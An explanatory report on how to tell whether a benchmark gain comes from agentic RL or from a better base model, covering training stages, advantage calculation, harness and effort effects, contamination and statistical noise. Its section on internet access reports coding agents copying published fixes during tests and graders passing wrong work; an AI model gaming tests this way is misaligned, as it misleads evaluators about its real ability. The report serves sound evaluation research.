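# Telling Agentic Training Gains from Improvements in General Model Quality

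## What a rise in a benchmark score can come from

A benchmark for language models is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for grading the results. Developers announce new models with their scores on a few public benchmarks, many of which now test agents, meaning models that use tools over many steps. The model receives a code repository and a bug report, or a computer terminal and a job to finish. It reads files, runs commands and edits code until it stops, and a program then checks the result. Two such tests recur below, SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 issues from real software projects, and Terminal-Bench, which has hard command-line jobs.

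Suppose a developer's new model scores 70% on a test like this, where the old one scored 40%. The new model may be better in general, or the developer may have trained it on the same kind of task or run the test differently. The score alone is not enough to tell which. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) used reinforcement learning to train an open-weight model, Kimi K2.7 Code, on 1,700 coding tasks built by their employer, the data company Surge AI. The model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 rose from 67.4% to 82.0%, although they left the original weights unchanged and trained only a small add-on. Without any training between the two measurements, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scores 53.2% on the same test at medium reasoning effort and 80.9% at maximum, according to the comparison tables in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report from the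 Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence.

### From pretraining to the test

A model goes through several training stages, each starting from the weights the previous one produced. The university's K2 Team documented every stage for a 375-billion-parameter open model (unrelated to Kimi K2.7), which serves as the example here. Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computing. The model trains on 15.1 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text, code, mathematics and scientific writing. At each position, the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. The resulting base model already holds most of the knowledge the finished system will have, but it only continues text and has not yet been trained to follow instructions or use tools.

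Mid-training comes next, and it is hard to classify as either a better base model or better-targeted training. *OctoThinker* (2025) defines it as a stage that needs more data and computing than post-training but less than pretraining, and traces the name to an OpenAI job description from mid-2024. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition. The K2 Team used about 1.9 trillion tokens in this stage. Mid-training resembles pretraining because the model still learns by predicting the next token, but the data are weighted toward what the finished model will have to do: long documents, reasoning, code, and records of agents at work.

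*Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026), a recipe from the chipmaker NVIDIA, describes a mid-training mixture. About 41% of the tokens are merged code changes, many with the issues that prompted them, which is close to what a model must produce on SWE-bench. Whole repositories make up 20%, repeated pretraining text another 20%, and traces of agents using tools 10%. NVIDIA removed material that overlapped with SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench. Even so, most of the gain came from the agent traces, the part of the mixture that most resembles post-training data. After identical fine-tuning, mid-training with the traces raised a small Nemotron model's score on SWE-bench Verified by 3.8 points, and mid-training without them raised it by 0.8. At the learning rate NVIDIA preferred for this model because it favored agentic gains, mid-training also lowered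 the score on a set of mathematics problems from 79.7 to 61.7, before any fine-tuning. A change made before post-training can therefore be as narrow as one made during it. For that reason, this report uses "base model" for a model after pretraining and "mid-trained model" for one that has also been through mid-training, whatever its developer calls it.

Post-training covers the rest. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates worked examples. The K2 Team generated its examples mainly with two models from other developers, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3, so some of the skill a model gains at this stage may come from those models. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces something without an example to copy, a grader scores it, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes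 the older form of RL as using one-step tasks, in which the model receives a prompt, writes one response and receives one reward. In agentic RL, a task lasts many steps, each action can change the environment, the model observes only part of the environment's state, and the reward may arrive only at the end.

Developers apply these stages in different orders. Mehta and colleagues used RL with no fine-tuning before it. The K2 Team used RL to train five specialist models in areas such as search and tool use, merged their weights into one model, and then fine-tuned it. Between the end of mid-training and release, the model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 rose from 37.8% to 70.2%, and the stages contributed different things. At the end of mid-training, 12.9% of attempts contained a loop in which the model spent five or more turns in a row trying to interrupt or quit something in the terminal. RL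 changed the form of these loops but did not make them rarer, and fine-tuning then removed them. The team says its RL tasks were unrelated to Terminal-Bench, so any gain from RL on that benchmark did not come from practicing for it.

Changing the harness or the effort setting can also change a score while the weights stay the same. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its tools, prompts and control loop, and the same model's score can differ by many points between two harnesses. The effort setting controls how much reasoning a model writes during a task, and a difference in this setting accounts for the 27.7-point gap between the two GPT-5.6 Luna scores.

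### One update of agentic reinforcement learning

Mehta and colleagues describe their training run in enough detail to follow a single update. The system draws a task, such as a repository at a fixed version with a request for a new feature, and opens it in eight separate sandboxes. In each one, the model writes some reasoning and a shell command, the sandbox returns the output, and this repeats until the model stops or reaches its length limit. Because the model samples its words at random, the eight attempts differ.

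A grader then runs two sets of tests. One set, which stays hidden from the model, checks the requested behavior. The other checks that what used to work still does, and it draws on the repository's own tests and, in about half the tasks, on further hidden ones. In the simplest scheme an attempt earns 1 if all of them pass and 0 otherwise. The system next converts the eight rewards into eight advantages:

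advantage of an attempt = (its reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

If one attempt in eight succeeded, the mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The success gets an advantage of about +2.65, and each failure gets about −0.38. If four of the eight had succeeded, each success would get +1 and each failure −1. A success therefore gets a larger advantage when it is rare within its group.

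Finally, the training algorithm changes the weights. It raises the probability of tokens the model wrote in attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it for those in attempts with a negative one, in proportion to the advantage. A cap limits the size of each update. The algorithm ignores tool output, which the model did not write. Every token in a successful attempt gets credit, even those in false starts, because the grader checked only the end state. Mehta and colleagues ran 16 tasks at a time, for a total of 128 attempts, and repeated the cycle 108 times.

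The coding-tool company Cursor leaves out the division by the standard deviation, according to its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). When all the attempts in a group are equally correct and differ only slightly in behavior, the standard deviation is tiny, and dividing by it turns a trivial difference into a large advantage.

### Why the result depends on the base model

When all eight rewards are equal, each one equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. With pass/fail rewards and a 10% chance of success per attempt, the chance that all eight fail is 0.9 to the eighth power, or about 43%. At a 5% success rate it is about 66%, and at 1% it is about 92%.

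Suppose a better base model raises the success rate on some set of tasks from 5% to 20%. The share of groups that contain both a success and a failure rises from 34% to 83%. With the same tasks, algorithm and computing budget, RL has about two and a half times as many groups to learn from. A developer who measured the model just before and just after RL would credit the extra improvement to RL, even though the better base model made it possible.

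The groups that do contain a success are also less informative when successes are rare. *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) points out that the update then depends on the one or two attempts that happened to work, so chance strongly affects what the model learns.

Developers have ways around this. Mehta and colleagues gave partial credit: an attempt earned the fraction of requested checks that it passed, and nothing if it broke existing behavior. An attempt that passes 3 of 12 checks then earns 0.25 and outranks one that passes 2, even if no attempt in the group finishes the job. The scheme suited their starting model, whose median failed attempt on DeepSWE, a benchmark of larger features, had passed 86% of the tests for the new behavior. Developers can also keep sampling a task until it has produced at least one success and one failure. If p is the success rate, *Single-stream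 Policy Optimization* (2025) puts the expected number of attempts at 1/(p(1−p)) − 1, which is about 10 when p is 10% and about 100 when p is 1%. The 43% figure therefore applies to pass/fail rewards and fixed groups of eight, and a developer can improve on it with finer grading or more computing, unless the model gets nothing right at all.

In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) tested that limit on three small models. Qu taught each model two operations on five-digit strings, one that rotates the string and one that adds three to its first digit. The models carried out either operation almost perfectly. Qu then gave them 150 problems that required two to four operations in sequence, including both kinds, and none of the models solved any of them in 64 attempts per problem. After RL, two of the three still solved none. The third model's success rate rose to 48% because it had already solved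 a few of the training problems before RL. Its logs recorded at least one success on 6 of the 2,000. When Qu gave one of the two failing models 100 worked examples of combined operations, its success rate reached 6% before RL and 45% after it.

The same dependence applies to pretraining. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained 100-million-parameter models from scratch on arithmetic problems set in different kinds of stories, and varied how often one kind appeared in pretraining. Later RL on that kind of story transferred the skill to it when it made up 1% of the pretraining data, but not when it made up 0.1% or none. The models are small and the problems synthetic, so the 1% threshold may not hold for large models, but few other experiments control every stage of training.

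*PRISM* (Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) applied the same RL to models of 7 and 8 billion parameters with and without mid-training. Without mid-training, three of the four models stayed near zero on AIME, a hard mathematics competition, throughout RL. The comparison was not quite even, though, because the mathematics part of the RL data included only problems that a mid-trained Granite model had solved exactly once in 16 attempts. That model could only just solve these problems, and most models without mid-training presumably could not, so many of their groups of attempts would have contained only failures.

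### Three meanings of "better model"

Researchers who call a model better may mean that it predicts text better. They measure this by log-perplexity, the average negative log probability that the model gives to the actual next token. This prediction loss sometimes forecasts how well a model does after further training. Cursor gave a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model three different amounts of extra training on code, followed by the same fine-tuning and the same RL, and the versions with lower loss later earned higher rewards. At NVIDIA, Singhal and colleagues found that loss on held-out code and agent traces improved with mid-training but did not track results after fine-tuning closely enough to guide their choice of recipe. *ReMiT* (2026) likewise warns that a stronger base does not guarantee a stronger model after RL. The Cursor and NVIDIA results are compatible, because Cursor varied the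 amount of training within a single recipe, while NVIDIA needed to choose between recipes, which requires loss to be a more reliable predictor.

A better model can also mean one that does better on tasks it wasn't specifically trained for, or one that is more useful to people at work, which depends on speed, price and manner as well as correctness. Cursor holds that public benchmark scores are only loosely related to usefulness. The median task in its internal test, drawn from its own engineers' sessions, changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two common versions of SWE-bench. Cursor has an interest in the claim because it sells a coding product and built the rival test, but the difference in task size is clear.

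From here on, general model quality means how well a model does across tasks it was not specifically trained for, including tasks that no program can grade. Text prediction and usefulness at work count as evidence of it, but neither is a good definition. Prediction loss describes the base model and leaves out most of what post-training adds, while a price cut or a better interface can raise usefulness without any change to the model. A weakness of the chosen definition is that developers seldom disclose everything they trained on, so an outsider often has to argue that a task was new to the model.

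This definition depends on how broad an improvement is, not on which training stage produced it. Showing that a gain came from post-training therefore doesn't show that it is narrow. If RL on coding tasks also makes a model better at unrelated work, the gain is general even though it came from agentic training. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes large-scale RL on coding agents that also raised results in mathematics and general reasoning. NVIDIA's mid-training run is the opposite case, because a change made before post-training helped software agents but hurt mathematics.

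### Why the sources of a gain do not simply add

Suppose next that a developer has changed both the base model and the post-training and wants to know how much each contributed. The invented scores below show what the developer would find by building all four combinations of old and new versions and running them on the same test.

| | Old post-training | New post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Old base | 40% | 55% |
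| New base | 46% | 70% |

The total gain is 30 points. Changing the base model first raises the score from 40 to 46, and the new post-training then adds 24. Changing the post-training first raises it from 40 to 55, and the new base model then adds 15. The base model therefore accounts for 6 or 15 points, depending on the order, and both figures are correct. The developer would have gained 6 points by changing only the base model, and would lose 15 by going back to the old one now.

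The new base alone adds 6 points and the new post-training alone adds 15, which together would bring the score to 61. The other 9 points are the interaction, the part of the gain that appears only when both changes are present. RL reinforces successful attempts, so a base that succeeds more often gives it more to reinforce, which is one reason to expect an interaction. One convention is to average each change's contribution over the two orders in which the changes could be made. This splits the interaction evenly, crediting 10.5 points to the base and 19.5 to post-training. These averages, known as Shapley values, always add up to the total gain, but they don't predict what either change would do alone.

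Interactions are not always large. In *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, Sengupta (2026) tested five architecture and optimizer changes in language models with about 50 million active parameters, running 16 of the 32 possible combinations twice each and comparing prediction loss. The large gains mostly added up, but an attention gate that slightly lowered the loss when added to the plain model gave no benefit on average across the tested combinations. However, all five changes acted within pretraining, and none determined how much another training stage could learn from, the way a base model does for RL.

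The PRISM experiments allow a rough check of whether the gains from mid-training and RL simply add. If they did, a mid-trained model's lead over one without mid-training would be the same before and after RL. For the Granite model, the lead in mathematics was about 40 points before RL and about 37 after. In science it fell from about 7 to 5, and in code it rose from 8.5 to 14. The code results therefore support the claim that RL needs mid-training, but in mathematics most of the final gap was already there when RL began.

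NVIDIA reports results for all four combinations of short or long fine-tuning, with and without mid-training. On SWE-bench Verified, the model scored 57.1 with short fine-tuning alone, 59.7 with long fine-tuning alone, 57.9 with mid-training and short fine-tuning, and 63.5 with mid-training and long fine-tuning. Mid-training therefore added 0.8 points under short fine-tuning and 3.8 under long. On a multilingual version of the test the pattern reversed, and mid-training added 8.2 points under short fine-tuning and 3.7 under long, possibly because the two changes partly supplied the same thing. Neither pattern deserves much weight, because Singhal and colleagues trained each version once and warn that differences of one or two points may be noise. The difference between mid-training's two gains on a test combines four scores, so if each score has an independent random error of one point, that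 difference has an error of two.

Outsiders rarely see all four scores in the invented table. A developer releases the old model and the new one, which correspond to the 40% and the 70%, and keeps the other two combinations private or never builds them. If the way of running the test also changed, through the harness or the effort setting, there are three changes, eight combinations and six possible orders in which to make the changes. The way of running the test is the only one of the three that an outsider can usually hold fixed, by running both models again under the same conditions.

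## Rule out changes in how the test was run

In the week before September 5, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each released a model with a score on DeepSWE, the benchmark of larger coding features. Meta reported 75.4% for Muse Spark 1.3, OpenAI 74.1% for GPT-6 Astra, Google 73.7% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and Anthropic 67.4% for Fable 5.1. Meta's lead doesn't establish that it had the best coding agent, because nobody had tested the four models side by side, as Marie pointed out in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (2026). Meta and Google took their competitors' DeepSWE scores from a public leaderboard, and OpenAI's tables contain blocks of numbers identical to Anthropic's.

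The companies also report different scores for the same older models. On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, Anthropic reported 26.9% for its own Opus 5 and 19.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, while Meta reported 50.3% and 46.7% for the same two models. Marie attributes gaps of this size to the benchmark revision, harness, tools, budgets or scoring, but the companies published too little about their setups to tell which.

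Some of the conditions are known. Meta ran DeepSWE in mini-swe-agent, a minimal open-source harness, at the "max" effort setting, according to the developer site Tenten. Customers could not yet use that setting because Meta was holding it back for safety testing, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Says Muse Spark 1.3 Beats GPT-5.6 Sol at Coding*. The version they could use scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's independent index of reasoning, coding and agentic work, while Fable 5.1, last of the four on DeepSWE, led with 66. The index covers more than coding, so this result doesn't refute Meta's figure, but it is a reason not to read the DeepSWE scores as a ranking of models.

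### The harness

Claude Opus 4.5 scores 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, in one standardized harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding tool. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites this 9.5-point gap as one of several that exceed the 2 to 4 points researchers often report as progress between models. The harness determines how much of a long file the model sees, how it makes edits, what it keeps in memory as the session grows, and what happens when a command fails.

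Changing the harness can lower a model's score because the model runs out of time, even if it is able to do the tasks. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re kept the OpenAI model fixed on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and replaced OpenAI's Codex harness with Terminus 2. Accuracy fell by up to 29.9 points, but the gap closed when they raised the time budget for each task. Scores can also depend on how the harness is connected to the benchmark. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which the same harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one.

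The harness can have a small effect when test conditions are more even. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested three open-weight models in three harnesses on 642 repaired tasks, with the same 50-minute limit and no internet access. The best and worst harness differed by 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for a weaker model, Inkling. The first two models scored at least 95.6% in every harness, which left little room for a difference. The harness still affected token use, with Kimi K3 using 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one harness and 2.6 million in another.

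An analyst therefore can't correct for a change of harness by subtracting a standard number of points. The change can also affect some models more than others. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how similarly different harnesses rank the same models, with higher values meaning more similar rankings. The values ranged from 0.15 on a web-browsing benchmark to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, though the 0.15 estimate is very uncertain, with an interval from almost 0 to 0.58.

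Running the old and new models in the same harness removes differences between harnesses, but that harness may suit one model better. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* recommends using several harnesses when the aim is to compare models. If the gain appears in only one, training may have fitted the new model to that harness, and the question becomes whether the gain transfers to others. Each model can also be run in its developer's preferred harness, but this compares products rather than models alone. Mixing the two kinds of score can produce a spurious gain. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) finds that developers' own scores are 2 to 4 points higher than those from independent runs of the same models, and attributes the difference to harness choices.

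### Internet access and answers found during the test

Benchmark designers often build coding tasks from bugs that public projects have already fixed, so an agent with internet access can find the published fix. The AI company Poolside documented such a case on Terminal-Bench 2.0 in its May 11, 2026 post *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*. *When an Agent Passes the Test but Misses the Point*, by the data company Appen, recounts how GPT-5.4, running in Codex, searched the web for a published solution to the task it was supposed to work out. Poolside saw similar behavior in several leading agents. Appen, which helped Poolside detect the behavior, cautions that the case does not show that OpenAI trained the model to exploit the benchmark.

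The Terminal-Bench team now gives such attempts a score of zero and requires a full record of every passing attempt. The team distinguishes reward hacking, where a model passes by exploiting a loophole, from cheating, where a submitter alters the test or supplies answers. It has found both on its leaderboard.

*Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, by Jain at Cursor, measures how much this access can add to a score. An auditing agent read Claude Opus 4.8's records from SWE-bench Pro and judged that the model had retrieved the known fix in 63% of its successes. Jain then hid the projects' later history, restricted internet access and ran the test again. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%.

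If 63% of Opus's successes were copies, they made up about 55 points of its original score. Its score fell by only 14 points, so it could apparently solve most of those tasks without copying. Similarly, Dan and colleagues found that a frontier model passed 351 tasks by copying published solutions, and still passed 237 of them after they blocked the source. Counting copied answers therefore overstates how much copying inflates a score, and rerunning the test with the source blocked gives a better measure.

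Newer models look up answers more often, so running both models under the same conditions does not remove this problem. With open access and maximum effort, Opus 4.6 scored 76.3% on the multilingual version of SWE-bench and Opus 4.8 scored 91.2%, a gain of about 15 points. With restricted access they scored 76.1% and 82.0%, a gain of about 6. More than half the apparent improvement therefore depended on access to outside material. Some of that use may have been legitimate, since the restrictions also block ordinary documentation. Jain found smaller differences for GPT models. Cursor competes with Anthropic, but its own model's score fell the most on SWE-bench Pro when access was restricted.

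Training may cause a model to take these shortcuts. NIST, the US standards agency, notes that models may have had chances to learn reward hacking during reinforcement learning. In that case, agentic RL raised the score, but not by making the model better at the work.

### Effort, limits and attempts

The effect of the effort setting, which was large for GPT-5.6 Luna, also depends on internet access. In Jain's table, moving Opus 4.8 from low to maximum effort added 11.7 points on the multilingual test with open access and 7.7 with restricted access, so part of the benefit probably came from more searching. Developers often launch a model with a new top effort setting. If they compare the model at that setting with an older one at a lower setting, the difference in scores includes the effect of the extra computing.

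Limits on tokens, time and hardware matter for the same reason. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard run and Opus 5 used 6.5 billion, so a tight token limit would lower Sonnet's score far more. Under a tight time limit, a faster model can also score higher without being able to solve anything new. The Terminal-Bench team ran the tasks with ample resources, looked for limits that would not affect the results, and settled on eight hours per task. According to ZenML, which maintains a database of AI engineering case studies, Anthropic had found that its scores on version 2.0 did not match the official leaderboard and traced differences of several points to computing infrastructure.

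The number of attempts can change a score without any change in the model or its settings. Pass@1 is the chance that one attempt succeeds, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of k independent attempts does. *SWE-agent* (2024) reports that over six runs on a smaller version of SWE-bench, GPT-4 solved an average of 17.9% of tasks per run and 32.7% at least once. The difference remains large for recent models. On SRE-Bench, a test of reverse engineering, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55.9% on the first attempt and 68.7% within four, while GPT-6 Astra scored 88.0% and 99.2%, according to OpenAI figures reported in noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Astra leads by 32 points on first attempts and by 31 within four, but comparing its four-attempt score with Sol's first-attempt score would show a lead of 43.

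A score labeled pass@1 may also come from several attempts. *Understanding AI Benchmarks* describes developers who run agents in parallel, take their consensus and count it as one run. Users could do the same, so the score is real, but it measures a more expensive system than a single agent.

### Benchmark versions and graders

A benchmark can change between versions while keeping its name. Buchanan and colleagues found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, such as instructions that asked for too much and incomplete checks, and released the corrected set as version 2.1. Scores for 19 agents rose by up to 12 points, but their order hardly changed (rank correlation 0.958). A reader who compares an old model's score on 2.0 with a new model's on 2.1 could therefore mistake the effect of the corrections for an improvement in the model.

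A new version of a benchmark can also change the gap between models. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, replaced its benchmark with a harder one that uses more repositories and stricter grading. In *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 falls from 54.6% on version 1.1 to 45.5% on version 2.0, while SWE-2 falls from 50.0% to 23.9%. The gap between them grows from 4.6 points to 21.6. The harder tasks may separate the models better, or SWE-2 may have suited the earlier tasks unusually well. These scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

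The Terminal-Bench team now numbers versions to show users what to redo. If the first number changes, they must run the agents again. If the second changes, they need only regrade the old runs. If only the third changes, the old scores remain valid.

Evaluators may also leave out tasks. Epoch AI, a research group, reports that OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure trouble. If a model solved 70% of those 477, its score on all 500 could be anywhere from 67% to 71%. Epoch uses 484 of the problems. According to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, it also substantially upgraded its harness in February 2026, so its later results aren't comparable with its earlier ones.

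The grading rule can affect scores more than any of this. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.3* reports that the model scored 66.9% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, with partial credit and 32.0% when only complete success counted.

Graders also accept wrong work. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) found that an incorrect solution could pass on 23 of 100 sampled tasks from SWE-Bench Pro V2 and on 2 of 62 from Terminal-Bench 4.1. The first figure is surprisingly high because Dan and colleagues had just repaired or removed 480 of the original 731 tasks, with 23 engineers working 404 hours. These rates measure how many tasks have a weakness, not how often models exploit it. Some undeserved passes also involve no exploitation. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) includes cases in which an agent put its work in the wrong file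 or stated facts missing from its sources and still passed.

### Leaked tasks and the retirement of SWE-bench Verified

If a model saw a test task and its solution during training, blocking internet access during the test doesn't remove that advantage. This contamination often comes from pretraining data, so it can make a new base model look more capable than it is. Training on tasks that resemble the test is different, because the model still has to solve something new.

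OpenAI helped create SWE-bench Verified in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for stopping, and the first is faulty grading. The company audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each one, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a particular implementation, such as a function name the problem never mentions. In 18.8%, they checked for features the description leaves out.

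That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. If none of them could be solved from the description alone, a model using only the description could score at most about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, which left little room for a real improvement to show.

OpenAI's second reason was contamination. It had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns per problem, and each of the three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered nearly impossible. In one, its reasoning used knowledge of a later release of the software, which contained the parameter the hidden tests required. This is good evidence that the models' training data included some of the material. But OpenAI did not estimate how many points contamination added to the scores,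 and a model that can recite a fix when prompted may not need it to solve the task.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates, based on a new audit, that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Some rejected correct solutions, while others tested so little that an incomplete fix could pass. Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because models were copying solutions from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the repaired version, but Dan and colleagues acknowledge that their safeguards cannot exclude memorization, because the fixes were public before the models were trained.

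### How much of a difference is chance

Even a sound benchmark run under identical conditions gives a noisy score. If each of n tasks counts once and a model solves a share p of them, the standard error of its score, the typical size of a chance deviation, is

standard error = √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

A model that scores 70% on 89 tasks, the size of Terminal-Bench 2.0, has a standard error of √(0.21 ÷ 89), or about 4.9 points. The difference between two such models' scores has a larger standard error, about 6.9 points if their results are independent. A 5-point lead is smaller than that and may be due to chance. The test would need about 670 tasks for that lead to equal two standard errors, the usual threshold for taking a difference seriously.

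Two models' results on the same tasks aren't fully independent, because a task that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. A fairer calculation uses only the tasks on which they disagree. If the new model solves 12 tasks that the old one fails, and fails 8 that the old one solves, it leads by 4 tasks, or 4.5 points, with a standard error of about 5.0 points. If it had gained 4 tasks and lost none, the same lead would be stronger evidence, but two equally good models that disagreed on 4 tasks would still produce a split that lopsided one time in eight. Developers rarely publish the task-by-task results needed for this comparison.

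*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) collected 60,000 attempts on SWE-bench Verified and found that a model's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run the researchers picked. Averaging several runs reduces that variation, but not the error that comes from the choice of tasks. A model that always solves the same 70% of an 89-task benchmark gets the same score every time, yet might do noticeably better or worse on another 89 tasks of the same kind.

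DeepSWE has 113 tasks, according to Vellum, which sells tools for building AI applications. Muse Spark's 1.3-point lead over GPT-6 Astra is therefore one or two tasks. If each company ran every task once, the standard error of that difference is nearly 6 points, and Muse Spark's 8-point lead over Fable 5.1 is only about 1.3 standard errors. Terminal-Bench 4.0 is smaller. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* lists 66 tasks, so a single score near 50% has a standard error of about 6 points.

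### What a release must disclose

A developer can settle many of these questions by rerunning its old model under the new model's conditions and publishing the records. Dan and colleagues come close to full disclosure: they list harness versions, effort settings and time limits, and release task-by-task grades and the 5,778 records of their harness comparison. Before anyone can attribute a gain to pretraining or post-training, a release has to give the following for both models:

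- the exact model version, and whether customers can use it at the tested settings
- the harness and its version, including prompts and tools, and any adjustments for this model or benchmark
- the effort setting and the limits on tokens, time and hardware
- what the agent could reach during the test, especially the internet and the project's later history, and how the developer checked for copied answers
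- the number of attempts per task, how the developer chose among them, and how it counted crashes, refusals and timeouts
- the benchmark version, the grading rule and any omitted tasks
- what the developer did to keep the tasks and their solutions out of the training data, and what it found when it checked
- the result on each task in each run
- the origin of every score that the developer did not measure itself

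## Find out whether the base model changed, and by how much

If two models are tested under the same conditions and their scores still differ by more than chance explains, the difference comes from their training. The next step is to find out whether they share a base model. If they do, the difference arose after pretraining. If they don't, an analyst still has to measure how much better the new base is, because a developer can replace a base model without improving it much.

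### Which releases share a base

Developers of closed models rarely disclose which base a release uses, and version numbers don't reliably indicate it. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, claims that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the base of GPT-4o, a model from May 2024. It attributes 18 months of OpenAI's gains to post-training alone. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5* reports that OpenAI released a model with a new base in April 2026, but it quotes no OpenAI statement confirming this.

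OpenAI's own statements are vaguer. *Introducing GPT-5.5* (OpenAI, 2026) calls the model "a new class of intelligence" and says OpenAI trained it with NVIDIA's GB200 and GB300 systems, which could refer to pretraining, post-training or both. The most specific remarks come from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, but only secondhand. According to a forum user, gw, in *gw's Shortform* (2026), Brockman described the model, codenamed Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. One viewer of an interview also recalls Brockman saying something like "I think of Spud as a new pre-train", which is weaker than saying that it is one.

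Outsiders therefore work from indirect clues, starting with the specifications that OpenAI publishes for customers.

| | Knowledge cutoff | Price per million tokens, input / output | Context length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | September 2024 | $1.25 / $10 | 400,000 |
| GPT-5.2 | August 2025 | $1.75 / $14 | 400,000 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | August 2025 | $1.75 / $14 | 400,000 |
| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | $2.50 / $15 | 1,050,000 |
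| GPT-5.5 | December 2025 | $5 / $30 | 1,050,000 |

A later knowledge cutoff suggests a new base model but doesn't prove it, because mid-training an existing base on recent text also makes the cutoff later. A higher price may mean a larger model, a longer context, or a higher profit margin. Speed is even less informative. GPT-5.5 costs twice as much per token as GPT-5.4 but generates tokens just as fast, and OpenAI attributes that speed to redesigning how it serves the model.

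A model's factual recall is a better clue. Outside researchers have asked models when various public figures died and plotted the accuracy by month of death. Accuracy declines gradually in the months before the cutoff, partly because people keep writing about an event long after it happens, so the training data contains less text about recent deaths. Two models built on the same base should show nearly the same decline, including any odd dips. On these plots, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 appear to share a base, which supports Kourabi and Patel's claim for models up to GPT-5.1. Some people still doubt it, arguing that GPT-4o handles text, images and sound natively and GPT-5 does not.

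It is harder to tell whether GPT-5.2 had a new base model. Its accuracy on the same questions is about half that of GPT-5.1, and the decline has a different shape. Some analysts conclude that GPT-5.2 had a new base, that GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 shared it, and that GPT-5.5 then had a larger one. The cutoffs in the table fit that account. Others think OpenAI kept the old base and trained GPT-5.2 to refuse to answer when unsure. On a test that counts refusals as errors, that caution would look like lost knowledge. Recording refusals separately from wrong answers would help decide between the two explanations, and anyone who runs this kind of test on two models should do so from the start.

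### Gains on an old base and on a new one

GPT-4o and o3 are the best fixed-base pair among OpenAI's models because the evidence for a shared base includes a measurement as well as outside inference. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that their pretraining losses were roughly equal, while their capability scores were 127 and 149. Lorica credits much of the 22-point gain to RL. Part of it also comes from test-time compute, since o3 writes out long reasoning before it answers and GPT-4o does not. Comparing two reasoning models removes most of that difference. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale estimated from many benchmarks, one Epoch AI table puts o1 at 142.7 and o3, four months later, at 147.1. If Kourabi and Patel are right about the shared base, post-training added 4.4 points in that time. The o3 scores of 149 and 147.1 come from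 different sets of estimates, so an analyst shouldn't subtract a score in one set from a score in the other.

For a change of base, the clearest pair is GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI compared in its announcement.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (research-level mathematics) | 27.1% | 35.4% | 8.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 75.1% | 82.7% | 7.6 |
| Expert-SWE (OpenAI's internal test of long coding tasks) | 68.5% | 73.1% | 4.6 |
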